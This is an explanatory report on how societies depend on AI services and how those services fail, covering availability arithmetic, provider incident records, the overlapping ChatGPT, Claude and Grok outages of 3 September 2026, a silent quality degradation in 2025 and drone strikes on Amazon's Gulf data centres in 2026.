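# Societal resilience when AI services fail during war, cyberattack or long outages

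## What it means for a society to rely on AI services

An AI service is an AI model that runs on a provider's computers and that people or other programs use over a network. Chatbots are the most familiar form, but companies' software also sends requests to the same models automatically. By February 2026, at least 700 million people used the leading systems every week, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and more than a billion people now use AI. Most of the strongest models run in a small number of data centres that a few companies own.

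A society is resilient to the loss of AI services if it can absorb the shock, keep its essential functions going and recover. AI services have failed for short periods, and other systems, such as electricity, telephones and payments, have failed for long ones. But no society has lost AI for weeks while depending on it heavily, so much of what anyone can say about that case is inference.

### From a phone to a model and back

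Someone at home who asks a phone assistant whether two medicines are safe together needs a charged battery and a working connection. The phone sends the question by radio to a home router, which stops when the mains power fails, or to a mobile mast, which usually has batteries for a few hours at most. The router and mast belong to the access network, the last stretch between a user and the wider internet. Long-distance cables, some of them under the sea, then carry the question to the provider's machines, which can be far away. *Smaller, Smarter, Closer* (2025) notes that popular services sit in centralised locations such as the United States, and gives network delays from tens to hundreds of milliseconds depending on the provider and the user's location.

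Several smaller systems have to work before the question reaches a model. The domain name system turns the service's name into a network address, a sign-in system checks the account, and a routing system picks machines with spare capacity. In the data centre, which needs its own electricity and cooling, specialised chips hold the model in memory and compute the answer a few characters at a time. The text then goes back to the phone over the same kinds of link.

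| Link | Do web search and email need it? | What is special to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Yes | Nothing |
| Local power | Yes | Nothing |
| Access network | Yes | Nothing |
| Long-distance cables | Usually | Few nearby copies to fall back on |
| Sign-in and routing | Yes, though search often works without an account | Routing must find free specialised chips |
| Data centre | Yes | Large clusters of those chips |
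| Model | Not for basic search or email | The model and the software that runs it |

Most of the chain, then, is ordinary internet, but the same break can disrupt an AI service more than email or the web. If a recipient's mail server goes down, the sender's server normally holds the message and tries again for days, and old messages stay readable on the phone. Web companies keep copies of popular pages on servers close to users, called content delivery networks. An AI answer to a new question does not exist until a model computes it, so there is nothing to copy in advance. In discussing delay, *Smaller, Smarter, Closer* notes that such networks shorten the data's trip but cannot replace the remote computation. The same limit applies during outages. The difference between AI services and the web is shrinking in search, where engines now put AI-written summaries above their results.

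The parts specific to AI services can also fail in ways that email cannot, such as through wrong model settings. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 severe incidents into infrastructure failures, wrong model settings, faults in the inference engine (the software that runs a model on its chips) and operational mistakes. Infrastructure was the primary cause in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which covers Microsoft, so the AI-specific parts are not obviously the weakest. The clearer difference from other cloud services was how long engineers took to contain an incident.

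### Degrees of reliance

The effect of a break in the chain depends on what the user was doing. Sometimes AI is only a convenience, and a person who wanted a recipe can open a cookbook. Sometimes the work slows, as when a translator goes back to translating every sentence by hand and finishes half as many pages. Sometimes the work stops because no person or simpler tool at hand can take over, as at a firm that has automated its customer line and laid off its human agents, or in an ordering system that calls a model at every step.

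These degrees of reliance describe a task in a particular workplace, so the same model can be a convenience for one worker and indispensable to another. The degree depends on substitutability, which is how easily another provider, a simpler tool or people can do the work of the missing AI. It also depends on how long the outage lasts. An insurance office that handles claims at half speed is only slow on the first day, but after a month its backlog may be so long that, for somebody with a flooded house, the office has in effect stopped handling claims.

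Surveys measure how many people and firms use AI and how often, rather than how much they rely on it. In Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, an ongoing survey of US employees, 16% used AI daily at work as of August 2026, 32% used it at least a few times a week, and 53% at least a few times a year. Daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% in the seven other industries. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), a Gallup article from November, reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort.

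Firms give lower figures. In the latest US Census Bureau business survey, reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), 25.0% of establishments use AI and 28.2% expect to within six months. Among computing and publishing firms, more than 60% use it. The overall share has risen fairly quickly. It was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share is higher when firms are weighted by employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, and that these firms accounted for 32% of employment. Workers also report more use than their employers do. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025, while 41% of individuals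 used generative AI for work that November.

None of these figures measures reliance. A manager who has a chatbot polish twenty emails a day would hardly miss it. A hospital pharmacy might consult an AI system only twice a month, but on cases that nobody on the night shift can work out alone. The pharmacy relies on AI more, even though the manager uses it far more often.

Surveys also miss some dependence entirely. The Economic Innovation Group (2026), a US research organisation, warns that specialised software may contain AI without the worker's knowledge, and that the share of tasks people do with AI varies dramatically among those who do know. Goldschlag, writing in the group's newsletter, compares a business whose workers need AI to make what customers pay for with one that has only automated its customer service, though both "use" AI. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about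 AI in "producing goods or services"; since then, as the Federal Reserve (2026) notes, it has asked about "any of its business functions". The new question captures more AI use, but the old one was probably a better measure of reliance.

Better measures of reliance cover individual tasks. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed workers the ten most important tasks of their occupation, asked which ones they regularly perform, and then asked which of those they had used generative AI to help with. The answers show which tasks workers use AI for, but finding out what happens when they lose access to it would require taking it away and observing them.

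Indirect evidence suggests that in most US workplaces, losing AI services would slow work rather than stop it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that among firms that use AI, 66% use it solely to augment tasks and 57% use it in three or fewer business functions. In May 2026, Gallup found that 65% of employees in organisations with AI credited it with improving productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. This is moderately reassuring, but the paper's Census figures are almost a year old, and averages are a poor guide to the few firms on which many others depend. For example, if a payment processor cannot run without an AI model, losing that model could disrupt a thousand shops that don't need one themselves.

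Individuals can also come to rely on AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, describes a cluster of users who dismiss other kinds of support and feel acute distress when the AI is unavailable. It includes the statement "my brain cannot hold structure alone". Many of the people in such conversations were in severe crisis, so they do not represent the typical user. The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) understood dependence as habitual use, efficiency and delegation, and also as a loss of ability.

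### Four kinds of loss

An outage is the most obvious kind of failure because the service stops answering or returns errors. People can therefore see that they need to switch to a fallback, meaning another way to deliver the service. The failures of September 2026 were outages, and *AIDA* (2026) provides a registry of disruptions at 30 AI providers from January 2025 to October 2026.

Silent degradation gives no such signal, because the service keeps answering while its answers get worse. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) describes a company whose AI system retrieved documents and then wrote answers from them. A scheduled job rebuilt the document index with a new embedding model, the component that turns text into numbers so that software can compare meanings. The system still encoded users' questions with the old model. The average similarity score between questions and retrieved documents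 dropped from 0.78 to 0.41, yet the system kept fetching the usual number of documents and writing fluent answers from irrelevant ones. This lasted nine days, until a user complained.

People can partly adjust when AI advice gets worse. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed five public studies with 1,074 participants. In the chess study, the experimenters lowered the quality of the AI's help partway through, and players' results fell sharply and then partly recovered. Misleading advice also hurt performance in judging art and in dermatology. Distrusting all advice doesn't solve the problem, because the participants in the art study who held up best against wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right.

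Withdrawal of access happens when a provider closes an account, or when a government orders the provider to stop serving a company or a country. The service still works for everyone else. Engineers cannot fix this, because restoring access depends on a contract, a court or a negotiation. Switching to a second provider helps only if the same order does not bind that provider too.

The widest loss occurs when the power or the network fails, because the obvious substitutes for AI (a web search, an email to a colleague, a call to a helpline) may fail at the same time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several systems that people had thought independent. A model stored on a laptop still works without the network, but in a power cut it runs only until the battery dies. When many services fail together, it is also hard to tell how much of the damage is due to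 the loss of AI.

### Measuring resilience

Bengio and colleagues similarly define a resilient society as one whose systems withstand or soften a shock, recover, and then change so that the next shock does less harm. Their examples mostly concern harm that AI helps to cause, such as cyberattacks, though one is a design that keeps people in the loop so that critical functions continue when an AI system fails. They found little concrete evidence on whether most resilience measures work. The word is also used more loosely. The 386 experts canvassed for *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) mainly discussed how people might cope with AI's growing influence, which is almost the opposite problem from coping with its absence.

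Engineers draw resilience as a curve. Performance runs level, drops when the shock comes, stays low for a while and climbs back. The simplest measure of the damage is the area between normal performance and actual performance. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces the idea to work by Bruneau and colleagues on earthquakes in 2003, and *Quantitative evaluation of consecutive resilience cycles in stock market performance* (2019) gives their formula:

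Loss = ∫ [100 − Q(t)] dt, from t₀ to t₁

Here Q(t) is performance at time t as a percentage of normal, t₀ is the moment before the shock, and t₁ is the moment after recovery.

Two invented cases illustrate the measure. In the first, an AI service fails completely for four hours, then recovers in a straight line over the next four. The outage contributes 4 × 100 = 400 and the recovery ½ × 4 × 100 = 200, for a total of 600 percentage-point-hours, equivalent to six hours without any service. In the second, the service runs at 90% of normal for two weeks, or 336 hours. The loss is 336 × 10 = 3,360 percentage-point-hours, equivalent to 33.6 hours without service. The second failure might never make the news, but its loss is more than five times as large.

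Liu applies the same arithmetic to people. He expresses a person's performance as a fraction of their level before the AI got worse, averages the shortfall over the observation period, and subtracts that average from one. Over the same two-week window, a function that followed the first curve would score about 0.98 and one that followed the second 0.90.

The calculation above uses Q(t) for the performance of the AI service, but what matters to a society is the work that gets done. Suppose the short outage hits three offices. The first uses AI only as a convenience, so its output stays at 100% and it loses nothing. The second produces 30% less when AI is completely unavailable, with the shortfall shrinking in proportion as the service recovers, so it loses the equivalent of 1.8 hours of work. The third depends wholly on the model and loses the equivalent of all six hours. A good fallback therefore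 reduces the lost output even if the outage lasts just as long.

A serious weakness of the measure is that it treats every hour of loss alike. If an emergency line is dead for four hours, people may die, while if a tax office runs 10% slow for two weeks, staff may have to work some overtime. Analysts should therefore report the depth and duration of the loss as well as the area. Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026), in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, add that the result depends on where the analyst marks the start and end of each stage, and that analysts who do this by hand disagree. When a service degrades silently, they may have to guess when the loss began.

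Measuring a curve of this sort also requires a disruption. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes assessing a country beforehand, using three groups of indicators. Vulnerability covers the background conditions that expose a society to harm, such as national reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers what helps in the immediate aftermath, such as emergency services and available specialists. Adaptive capacity covers the policies that reduce risk over years. An exploratory trial on Australia gave no overall score. The main practical difficulty was that, without an ideal level or scores from other countries for comparison, it was hard to tell whether Australia's results were good enough.

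Their indicators cover AI-enabled cyber, chemical and biological attacks, leaving chronic over-reliance on AI and AI failures in financial markets to future work. Extending the indicators to the loss of AI services would require, at least, data on which essential tasks stop without a model and how many people can still do them by hand. The usage surveys collect neither.

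## How AI services fail in ordinary times

AI providers publish records of how often their services stop. The standard measure is availability, the share of time a service works. Calculating availability with a backup also shows how much the backup can help and how easily most of that benefit is lost.

### The arithmetic of availability

Engineers calculate availability from two averages:

A = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

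MTBF, the mean time between failures, is how long a service runs on average from the end of one failure to the start of the next. MTTR, the mean time to repair, is how long it takes on average from the start of a failure until the service works again. A service that runs for 199 hours and then fails for one has an availability of 199/200, or 99.5%. So does a service that runs for 199 days and then fails for a whole day, although its users would have a much worse time. (Some studies measure MTBF from the start of one failure to the start of the next. The repair time is then already inside it, and the formula becomes (MTBF − MTTR) / MTBF.)

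A request to an AI service passes through several links, and all of them have to work. If they fail independently, their availabilities multiply:

A = A₁ × A₂ × A₃ …

Suppose an access network and a sign-in system each work 99.9% of the time and the model works 99.5% of the time. A user who needs all three gets an answer 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.995 = 99.3% of the time. That means about 61 hours a year without answers, compared with 44 from the model's outages alone.

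With backups in parallel, the user is cut off only when all of them are down at once, so it is the shares of downtime that multiply:

A = 1 − (1 − A₁) × (1 − A₂)

A hypothetical provider with 99.5% availability is down for 0.005 × 8,760 = 43.8 hours a year. If two such providers fail independently, both are down at the same time for 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025 of the year, or about 13 minutes. Paying for a second subscription therefore appears to reduce downtime by a factor of 200.

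Now suppose that a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from events that strike both at once. Those events leave both providers down for 0.0005 of the year, or 4.4 hours. The rest of their downtime, 0.0045 of the year each, still overlaps by chance for about 11 minutes. The total is about 4.6 hours, some 21 times as long as if all their outages were independent. Nearly all of it comes from the shared events, so adding a third provider exposed to the same events would barely help.

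### What the records show

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI published on their status pages up to August 2024. The median incident took about an hour to resolve, and more than 90% ended within ten hours. Between 6% and 8% lasted more than a day. Long incidents can affect only some users, though. In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) recorded a 66-hour fault that affected only people signing in to the iPhone app with an Apple account, most of them new users.

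The study's averages indicate more disruption than companies' reported availability suggests. ChatGPT had a new incident every 4.01 days on average, counted from start to start, and each took an average of 3.64 hours to resolve. If every incident had made ChatGPT unavailable to everyone, its availability would have been 96.2%. The figure calculated from OpenAI's outage records was 99.66%, which means less than a tenth as much downtime. Much of the gap arises because many incidents affect only some users or features, and some never count as outages. OpenAI also counts a minute of partial outage as 0.3 of a minute, although affected users lose the whole minute. Without this discount, ChatGPT's availability over those 19 months would have been about 99.4%.

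More recent figures cover rolling 90-day periods. Uptime Institute (2026), a data-centre research firm, reported the April figure below and called it substandard for enterprise services. Anthropic (2026) published the June and August figures on its status page, and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* compared that page with OpenAI's on 4 September. The API is the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model.

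| 90 days to | claude.ai | Claude API | ChatGPT | OpenAI APIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late April 2026 | – | 99.05% (about 20 hours down) | – | – |
| 10 June 2026 | 98.82% (25 hours) | 99.17% (18 hours) | – | – |
| 26 August 2026 | 99.36% (14 hours) | 99.46% (12 hours) | – | – |
| 4 September 2026 | 99.4% (13 hours) | 99.5% (11 hours) | 99.64% (8 hours) | 99.94% (1 hour) |

The invented provider above was therefore realistic. But providers report their own availability, and their figures can be odd. On 4 September, OpenAI's status page showed 100% availability over the previous 90 days for Codex, its coding agent, even though OpenAI had logged an incident affecting four Codex components the day before. Presumably it classed the errors as degraded performance, which doesn't count as downtime.

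Anthropic reported 100% availability for Claude for Government over the same 90 days in which claude.ai was down for 14 hours. Fewer people use the government version, so fewer may notice small faults. Still, the difference suggests that many failures come from user demand and the systems around the models, and that a separate deployment can avoid them.

User reports can be used to check the companies' figures. Ookla, which runs the outage-reporting site Downdetector, counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its usual number of reports. According to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, four AI services had 6 such days in total in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Of the 51, Claude had 39, Gemini 7, Microsoft's Copilot 3 and ChatGPT 2. The measure overstates the problems of fast-growing services, because their usual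 number of reports lags behind their number of users. The largest single spike was roughly 68,000 reports about ChatGPT on 2 December 2025.

Claude has since become more stable. The monitoring site Pingoru (2026) recorded 44 incidents for claude.ai in July 2026, 22 in August, 9 in September and 6 in the first 23 days of October. But on 13 November Anthropic logged several hours of problems, first with sign-in in the morning and then with the website, the API and its coding tool.

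When companies do explain a failure, the cause is often a routine change. According to OpenAI (2026), a new routing configuration on 14 July 2026 sent ChatGPT's web traffic to too few of the available machines. They became overloaded, and some users could not load ChatGPT or sign in for about 40 minutes. Eleven days later, a configuration update introduced routing that was incompatible with the running version of an internal service, which then could not fetch users' data. Engineers undid the update, but according to OpenAI a separate bug in the deployment system interfered, and users had a second period of errors. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) counted this outage as the company's fourth incident in four days.

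Chu and colleagues found a post-mortem, a published account of the cause, in only about 6% of incident reports.

### The failures of 3 September 2026

On Thursday 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (still often called xAI), all failed within an hour and a half of one another. Walker (2026) noted in an early Axios report, *Widespread AI outage underway*, that outages are common but it is unusual for all three services to go down at once.

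Claude's Sonnet 5 model produced errors from 12:37 to 12:56 UTC. Claude's main outage began at about 13:23 and affected several of Anthropic's strongest models, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. Grok began failing at 13:30 on its website, in its apps, through its API and on the social network X. ChatGPT and Codex began failing at 14:43.

| Service | Began (UTC) | Ended (UTC) | Cause given by the company |
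|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:05 | An outage at its "Memphis compute center" |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 15:17 or 16:55 | "A routing error" |

OpenAI gave two end times for the ChatGPT outage. It told reporters that it had fixed the routing error by 15:17 (Xinhua, *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages*, 2026), but its status entry ran from 14:58 to 16:55 (Pulsetic, *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex*, 2026). Xinhua also describes a further period of errors after the first. In *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, Ticong (2026) calculated from the companies' incident records that all three services had problems at the same time for 93 minutes, but the overlap is 34 minutes if the earlier end time is used.

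At the peak in the United States, Downdetector received more than 35,000 reports about ChatGPT, compared with roughly 1,400 for Claude and 1,200 for Grok. It also received about 500 for Google's Gemini, so some outlets reported that four providers were failing. Google confirmed no Gemini outage, and CircleID found no matching incident in Google's published incident history. A few hundred complaints on a day when AI outages were widely discussed are weak evidence that Gemini failed. Some of those users may have had a different problem or have been trying Gemini for the first time that morning.

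SpaceXAI gave the most specific cause and apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Musk promised corrective action, but Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) noted that the company did not disclose what had gone wrong in Memphis.

Anthropic is one of those partners. In May it agreed to rent all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Anthropic also uses computing infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

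### A shared site, a rush of users or coincidence

A shared site best explains the failures of Claude and Grok. They began within about seven minutes of each other, and one company rents a data centre from the other in the city where the outage occurred. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a machine-written summary, mentions errors labelled "overloaded", which users would see if Anthropic had suddenly lost part of its capacity. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) shows that Anthropic announced it had identified the cause at 13:41, 15 minutes after opening the incident. The trouble lasted another two and a half hours. Both the quick diagnosis and the slow recovery would be expected if engineers knew at once that a site had failed but then had to move its work elsewhere. Claude also recovered about 50 minutes before Grok, which is plausible for a company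 with other suppliers.

None of this proves that the two failures were linked. Anthropic has never publicly connected its failure to Memphis. It did not blame a supplier this time, although six days earlier it had blamed "an issue with an upstream cloud provider" for a different incident. SpaceXAI also has a second large data centre in Memphis, Colossus 2, and its apology did not make clear which one had failed.

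Chance could explain why the two services failed together, but not why SpaceXAI apologised to its partners. If we generously assume that Grok has a failure this serious every week, the chance that one begins within seven minutes of a given Claude incident is 14 minutes out of 10,080, or one in 720. Claude was having about 40 incidents a month in the spring and early summer, so a match would occur by chance about once in 18 months. Most Claude incidents were much smaller than this one, so a chance match with one this serious would be rarer.

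OpenAI's failure started more than an hour after the others, and the company gave a different kind of cause. Nothing published so far ties OpenAI to the Memphis site. Notebookcheck found no incident in Microsoft Azure's public history to match early coverage, which suggested a fault in an Azure region that all three companies use. Amazon and Google also reported no downtime in their clouds, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, told ITPro that its services were working normally.

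Some people on X proposed a domino effect, in which users of Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overwhelmed it. International Business Times' *OpenAI ChatGPT Down?* describes increased activity at rival assistants during an earlier ChatGPT outage, but gives no figures. A routing error doesn't rule out a rush, because extra traffic can expose a bad configuration that would have been harmless on a quiet day. But the timing fits poorly, since people who lost Claude at 13:30 would have looked for a substitute within minutes, and ChatGPT held up for more than an hour. ChatGPT also has over 900 million weekly users, so the customers of two much smaller services might not add much to its load. Automated coding agents could be an exception, as each can generate far more work than a person typing questions.

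Coincidence is a plausible explanation for the overlap between the OpenAI and Claude failures. OpenAI logged 36 incidents in July and 19 in August. At those rates, the chance that at least one would begin during a period as long as Claude's failure is between 7% and 13%. The true chance was probably higher, because incidents cluster in American working hours and 14:43 UTC is mid-morning in New York. An OpenAI fault during a Claude outage should happen several times a year, though few people notice when both are small.

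The outages most likely came from one shared failure and a separate routing error at OpenAI, and a rush of users may have contributed to the routing error. The post-mortems do not confirm this. OpenAI has since marked its record of the incident "Write-up published", and its traffic data could show whether a rush of users came before the error. Only Anthropic or SpaceXAI can confirm that the failure in Memphis took down Claude, and neither appears to have published a post-mortem.

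### When the service keeps answering

Users knew something was wrong on 3 September, but in August 2025 Claude's answers had got worse for weeks while the service appeared to work. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, September 2025) describes what happened and remains one of the most detailed public accounts of silent degradation at a large provider.

Three faults overlapped. The first began on 5 August and initially sent 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version able to take in much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests sent many more to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. Once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too, so some users had repeated problems while others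 noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in that period had at least one message misrouted.

The other two faults began on 25 August. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally made the model produce characters that did not belong in the answer, such as Thai or Chinese characters in a reply to an English question. Anthropic also released a change to the code that selects each next piece of text. The change exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips, and the bug sometimes made the system discard the most likely next piece.

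Anthropic fixed the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after it began, and took until the middle of the month to roll out the fix. By comparison, the median outage in the study by Chu and colleagues took about an hour to resolve. Users had complained since early August, but at first their complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual ones. The company's quality tests did not catch the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. Because the three faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, the reports seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic introduced more sensitive tests and began running them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

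Availability figures do not capture any of this, because the servers kept running and returning answers. No one knows how often similar problems occur at other providers. A company that does not test the quality of its live service would have little to report.

### Why a second subscription is a weaker backup than it looks

The obvious precaution against an outage is to pay for two providers. In 2025, Chu and colleagues saw no correlation between failures at different companies and concluded that one service could back up another. Their counts slightly weaken that conclusion. ChatGPT had an outage on 7 of the 29 days when Claude had one (24%), compared with 11% of all days in ChatGPT's record. However, the numbers are small, and both services fail more on weekdays, which would produce some overlap even without a shared fault.

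The figure of 13 minutes a year assumes that failures are spread evenly over the week. If two providers fail independently, but only during the same 40 working hours each week, both are down at the same time for about 55 minutes a year.

Shared suppliers are a bigger worry, and they have become more common since the study. Its data end in August 2024, when OpenAI relied on Microsoft's cloud and Anthropic on Google's. By September 2026 Anthropic was using Microsoft, Google, Amazon and a data centre owned by a direct competitor, the company behind Grok. Someone who had chosen Claude and Grok as independent backups would have had no reason to suspect that they shared a supplier unless they followed business news. Customers often cannot find out which suppliers a service depends on. During an incident in July 2026, OpenAI said it was working on a fix with an infrastructure provider but did not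 name the provider, BTW Media reported.

Many tools that look like separate products also depend on the same few models. On 3 September the makers of the coding tool Cursor announced that some of its functions had stopped because the models behind them had failed, according to *海外三大AI模型集体宕机近4小时* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, posted "We are still up" on X that evening, according to the same article. The safest second provider is probably one that shares as little as possible with the first, although it may raise other problems, such as data protection or model quality.

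Two products from the same company are usually poor backups for each other. In data from Chu and colleagues, 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of its tracked services. OpenAI kept its services more separate, and only 8% of its incidents affected all four. Another way of reaching the same provider can occasionally help. In November 2025, a faulty configuration at an outside network company blocked OpenAI's websites for about three hours, but OpenAI (2025) reported that its phone apps and API kept working.

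Switching between providers can also fail. A person with two chatbots can open another tab, but a company's software needs a mechanism that detects the failure and redirects requests, with working credentials and instructions that suit the other model. If two providers with 99.5% availability fail independently and the switch works nine times out of ten, the user is without service for about 4.6 hours a year. The total is the same if the switch always works but a tenth of failures strike both providers. With both weaknesses together, it is about 8.5 hours. The second subscription is still worth having, since a single provider would be down for 43.8 hours a year, but the downtime is far longer than the 13 minutes expected if failures were independent and the switch always worked.

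A switch to a backup provider can also appear to work when it has failed. Many companies send their requests through a gateway, a program that picks a provider and tries another if the first one fails. *ContinuityBench* (2026) points out that existing gateways treat every request as a separate transaction. If the provider fails in the middle of a conversation, the gateway passes only the latest message to the backup model. When a customer who has spent ten minutes explaining a billing error writes "yes, please cancel that one", the backup model answers without the messages that show what "that one" means. The gateway still records a success because it received a response.

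If an AI service's answers get worse without producing errors, a gateway that switches services only when it detects errors will not switch. Someone has to notice that the answers are bad, which took weeks in August 2025.

Ticong suggests taking the main model out of a workflow for a while to see whether employees can finish the same task with the backup, without requesting new access, rebuilding their instructions or waiting for an engineer. This test finds faults in the process of switching to the backup before an outage occurs. It cannot reveal that both models depend on the same data centre, because the backup runs normally during the test.

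## How war and cyberattack cut off AI services

A backup protects well against independent failures, but an attacker can aim at the main site and the backup together. Suppose that each of two data centres has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent accidents, both fail on the same day with a probability of one in a million. If the danger comes from an enemy who, after hitting the first site, also hits the second half the time, the probability is one in 2,000. The general rule is:

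P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

In a deliberate attack, which is a common-cause failure that somebody has planned, the last term can approach one.

Repairs also take longer in a war. Engineers may have to wait until a building is safe to enter, spare parts may be held up by a closed border or strait, and another strike can undo the repairs.

Attackers can also choose when to cut off a service. Roughly an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, a cyberattack disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite network that Ukrainian forces used. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States blamed Russia. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, though their operators had no part in the war.

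### The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, had one region in the United Arab Emirates and another in Bahrain. Each had three availability zones, which are separate data-centre sites meant to back one another up.

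At about 16:30 local time on Sunday 1 March, objects struck a data centre in one of the UAE zones and started a fire, according to AWS's public log (2026). Firefighters shut off both the mains supply and the backup generators, and engineers then needed permission to restore power. AWS at first reported a "localized power issue". It mentioned the objects about five hours after the strike, and took about a day and a half to confirm that drones had caused the damage.

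About 17 hours after the first zone failed, AWS reported that a second zone in the UAE had lost power. It had reported an incident in Bahrain three minutes earlier. Drones had directly hit two sites in the UAE, and another had landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. The strikes damaged buildings and power supplies, and in some places water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

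| 2026 | UAE region | Bahrain region | AWS's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | One zone fails | Working | Several hours |
| 2 March | Second zone fails | One zone fails | At least a day |
| 30 April | Cannot reliably support customers | Unavailable | Several months |
| 15 September | Data held only in one zone lost for good | Data held only in this region lost for good | No date |

After the first strike, Reuters reported a new disruption in Bahrain on 24 March, though w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) found no confirmation that drones had caused it. On 1 April, a day after threatening US technology companies, Iran struck another site in Bahrain. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire without naming the company. According to MEA Tech Watch's *Iran strikes Batelco headquarters in Bahrain*, regional outlets identified the site as a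 building of the telecom operator Batelco that housed AWS equipment. AWS dates the loss of its second Bahrain zone to April but has not publicly linked it to that strike.

In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed the central infrastructure of Amazon's Bahrain data centre. AWS had not confirmed this when w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) appeared. The AWS region was already offline, so a further strike would mainly have delayed repairs.

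Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that AWS gave up on recovering part of the data six months after the first strikes. AWS is still replacing equipment in the UAE and promises its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. Customers who had relied on the early forecasts and waited could have lost everything they stored there. However, AWS had been urging customers to leave since 2 March, and says that most Bahrain customers had moved before the region went offline in April.

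### Why losing two zones defeated the backups

AWS designed its main storage service, S3, to survive the complete loss of one zone, and it did so on 1 March. When a second UAE zone failed, many attempts to save or fetch files failed too. Customers could not start new servers anywhere in the region, although the third zone was still running. The web console they use to manage their systems also stopped working properly, which made it harder to move those systems out of the region.

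Spare computing capacity has a similar limit. If a company spreads its work evenly over n zones and wants to survive the loss of k of them, it needs n / (n − k) times the capacity the work requires. With three zones, surviving the loss of one takes 1.5 times the capacity. Surviving the loss of two takes three times the capacity, because the remaining zone must handle all the work. Few companies would pay for that much spare capacity to guard against an event that had never happened.

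AWS's log shows the two UAE zones failing 17 hours apart, although *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) describes their loss as simultaneous. The gap may have made the disruption worse. After the first strike, AWS advised customers to use the other two zones, and the extra demand soon made some types of server hard to get. One of those two zones then failed, so some customers probably lost the replacement systems they had just set up.

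The remaining option was to move to a region in another country. AWS first suggested Europe, and later added the United States and the Asia-Pacific. Christian points out that banks, hospitals and public bodies often could not legally follow this advice because they have to keep their data inside national borders. Other customers had waited too long or had bad luck. One wrote on AWS's support forum, in a question titled *AWS Bahrain (me-south-1) Outage*, that they could still see their servers and disks on the screen, but every attempt to copy the data to another region failed.

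### What stopped, and how many services failed

On Monday 2 March, Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's mobile app and contact centre were unavailable, and the bank sent customers with urgent business to its branches. According to IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* (2026), Emirates NBD had delays in telephone and WhatsApp banking, and First Abu Dhabi Bank had intermittent faults online. The payment companies Alaan and Hubpay reported outages. Careem, a taxi and food-ordering app used across the Gulf, went down and was back on Tuesday. Two zones in AWS's UAE region were still down then, so at least some companies could restore service long before AWS repaired its buildings.

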